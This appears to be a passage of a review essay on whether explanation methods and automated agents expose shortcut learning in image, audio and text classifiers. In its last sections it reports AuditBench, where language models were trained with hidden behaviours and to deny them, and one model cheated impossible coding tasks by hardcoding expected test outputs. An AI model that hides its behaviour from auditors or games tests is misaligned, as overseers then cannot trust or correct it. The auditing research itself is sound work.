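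People who had neither explanations nor a warning gave the normal network and the shortcut network the same median rating, 4. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the shortcut network a point lower than the normal one, so these explanations did shift people in the right direction, but not far enough to stop a deployment. Training examples didn't help, since people shown them gave every network a 3. A one-point difference between medians is weak evidence, though, because warned users without explanations rated the shortcut network higher than the normal one, which only makes sense as noise.

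The study improves on the wolf experiment in most respects:

| | Wolf study, 2016 | Dog-breed study, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 graduate students with a course in machine learning | 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model |
| Warning | None, but two mistakes exposed the snow | Explicit for one random group, none for the other |
| Comparison without explanations | The same students, before they saw explanations | A control condition |
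| Normal classifier for comparison | No | Yes |
| Explanations | LIME | SmoothGrad, TCAV, influential training examples |
| Main result | Trust, and whether students named the snow | Willingness to recommend the classifier |

The last row favours the older study. Someone can discover a shortcut and still recommend the classifier. In the pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), users called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The published medians therefore don't show how many of the 200 found the signal.

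The 2022 tests didn't include LIME, so their results don't directly contradict the 2016 ones. LIME might well produce fewer false alarms, since greying out a tag the network doesn't use leaves the output unchanged, but it would do no better than the tested methods on an X-ray without a tag.

### Other tests with people

An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), tested 15 methods, including LIME. The researchers pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network on the resulting pictures. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The methods' maps generally marked the background, but their scores depended on which mask counted as the correct answer. Against a mask that gave all the credit to the background, LIME scored 0.59 and VarGrad, a gradient method, scored 0.075. Against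 a more lenient mask, which took account of each method's own map of the empty background, LIME scored 0.88 and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the shortcut classifier's maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. These results are more encouraging than the 2022 result, perhaps because a whole background is easier to notice than a tag. But everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. For the other faults tested, such as wrong training labels, participants relied mainly on the classifier's predictions.

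*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest repetition of the wolf experiment. Online workers saw photos of wolves and huskies with the outputs of a classifier that relied on the background. Some also saw attribution maps. They then had to predict the classifier's output for new photos without maps. Different people took part in each condition, so a second look at the classifier could not explain any difference between conditions.

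Over three sessions, people who had seen no maps were right 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 78% to 86% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps. People shown maps unrelated to the classifier were right 53% to 61% of the time, so highlighting alone didn't help. This is probably the best evidence that an explanation can lead people to a simple shortcut that nobody has named to them, although they knew they were supposed to work out the classifier's rule. No method helped on ImageNet photos, half of which were misclassified. People were right 59% to 62% of the time without maps and 50% to 63% with them.

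Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with a much simpler method, a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output. They generated pictures of two abstract animals that differ in leg position, and added weaker correlations with colour and with the shape of the body's blocks. In their main study, 240 people judged which attributes mattered to the model. Automatically discovered concepts did worse than the sorted grid. Counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the output, did about as well as the grid overall and better for some attributes. The participants were given the attributes, so they didn't have to think of the shortcut themselves. The result still weakens the case for explanation methods, because anyone can sort images by output without looking inside the network.

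### Choosing better examples

A defender of explanations could reply that the engineer looked at the wrong images. If 2% of the X-rays have a tag and she inspects 10 at random, she has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing at least one tag. With 100 X-rays, the chance is 87%. Ribeiro and colleagues had already found in their experiment with religious texts that people picked the better classifier more often when a procedure chose a varied set of examples than when they saw random ones.

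Another option is to choose the images with the most errors, but there may be few errors if the held-out images contain the same shortcut. Even a well-chosen group of failures may not identify the cause. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), such a group could reflect one shortcut, several, or images in which the object is hard to see.

### Automated searches

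Defenders can also point to shortcuts that people found without having planted them. The two ImageNet searches, by Singla's team and by Neuhaus and colleagues, found hundreds. Nobody had to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, but people did have to review a great many images. An older example is a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the photos. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists it alongside the wolf classifier that detected snow.

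Newer methods reduce that work. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that collects the stretches of sound that explanations mark and looks for sounds that recur across a class. In tests with controlled correlations, the method reliably exposed shortcuts, such as using laughter to identify "applause". A person still reviews the list of recurring sounds. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) combines shortcut discovery with a causal check.

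*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies sparse features to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It trains a classifier on several datasets together, then retrains it with one dataset left out at a time and compares the weights. Suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier but only 0.2 without a collection of company emails. The feature was probably a clue to the collection, such as email formatting, and not to the attack. The comparison can reveal this even if nobody suspected email formatting beforehand. But the method needs several datasets with different quirks, so it couldn't have found the snow in 20 photos from a single source.

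Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, go further and automate the tester. Their agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, works in a loop:

1. Look at the images that the network scores highest and propose an attribute it may rely on.
2. Generate and edit images to test the proposal, for example by changing the colour of a suit.
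3. State a conclusion, then generate new images with and without the attribute.
4. If the network's scores don't separate the two sets, revise the conclusion and start again, up to ten times.

Li and colleagues tested their agent on 130 models with planted attributes. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of simpler methods, and they improved over successive rounds. The agent did less well when the planted attribute was unexpected, as in an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find shortcuts nobody would think of. The researchers suspect that the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates.

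The agent also struggled when a model needed only one of two attributes. It found both in only 20% of cases, compared with 80% when the model needed both at once, though there were only five models of each kind. It probably stopped once it had found one. The bird-feeder shortcut for "hummingbird" is this kind of case.

Li and colleagues built each of the 130 models from an object detector and a second model that lowers the score when the attribute is missing, instead of training an ordinary classifier. Every shortcut therefore already had a description in words. For networks they hadn't altered, the agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. They say nobody had documented these shortcuts before. A person could have guessed both, but apparently nobody had checked. The agent found them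 by changing the images and observing the output, without reading any internal variables.

### Tests that give the shortcut away

Most studies of whether explanations expose a shortcut tell participants more than an engineer debugging a model would know. In the user study from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, participants read instructions describing a wolf classifier that learned to detect snow, then mark which concepts in a list are spurious. The list already includes some concepts that are likely to be spurious. The study is a reasonable test of whether people can remove shortcuts, but it doesn't test whether they would suspect one without being told.

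The planted shortcuts also tend to be crude. According to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), tests with text mostly use shortcuts already reported in earlier work, or plant extreme ones. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a better design, putting a coloured patch on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training photos of dogs, in 17 steps, and then checking whether the model classifies a ship with the patch as a dog. A test like this can show how strong a shortcut has to be before a method finds it.

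### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

The most reasonable defence of explanations is that they can suggest what to test, even if they can't prove anything. If an explanation suggests that the network may use the tag, a tester can check by adding the tag to other X-rays. False alarms then matter much less, because a quick experiment can rule them out, but missed shortcuts matter as much as before, because the tester has nothing to follow up. So the poor results for blur, and for images without the signal, count against explanations even when they are used only to suggest tests.

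In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well automated investigators turn evidence into hypotheses. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. Although these are chatbot habits rather than classifier shortcuts, the investigator has the same problem as the engineer, except that it knows there is something to find. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

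With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask that model about policy, and successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Other tools reached 14 or 15 on the same model.

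In another case, the sparse features weren't enough to expose a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a good clue, a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but picking the right one from a huge number of possibilities is hard.

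Stronger agents may do better, and both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 are well behind the best current models. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training could be spread more widely.
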